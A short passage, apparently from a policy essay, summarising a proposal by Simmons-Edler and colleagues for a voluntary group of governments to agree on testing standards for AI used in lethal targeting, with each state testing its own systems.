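Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary group of governments that would agree on how to test AI used in targeting and other decisions about lethal force. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal how they worked, but other governments would have little assurance that the tests were honest. Still, the group could address failures in combat that a civilian agency would never examine, and governments could create it without first deciding which commercial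 models count as military.
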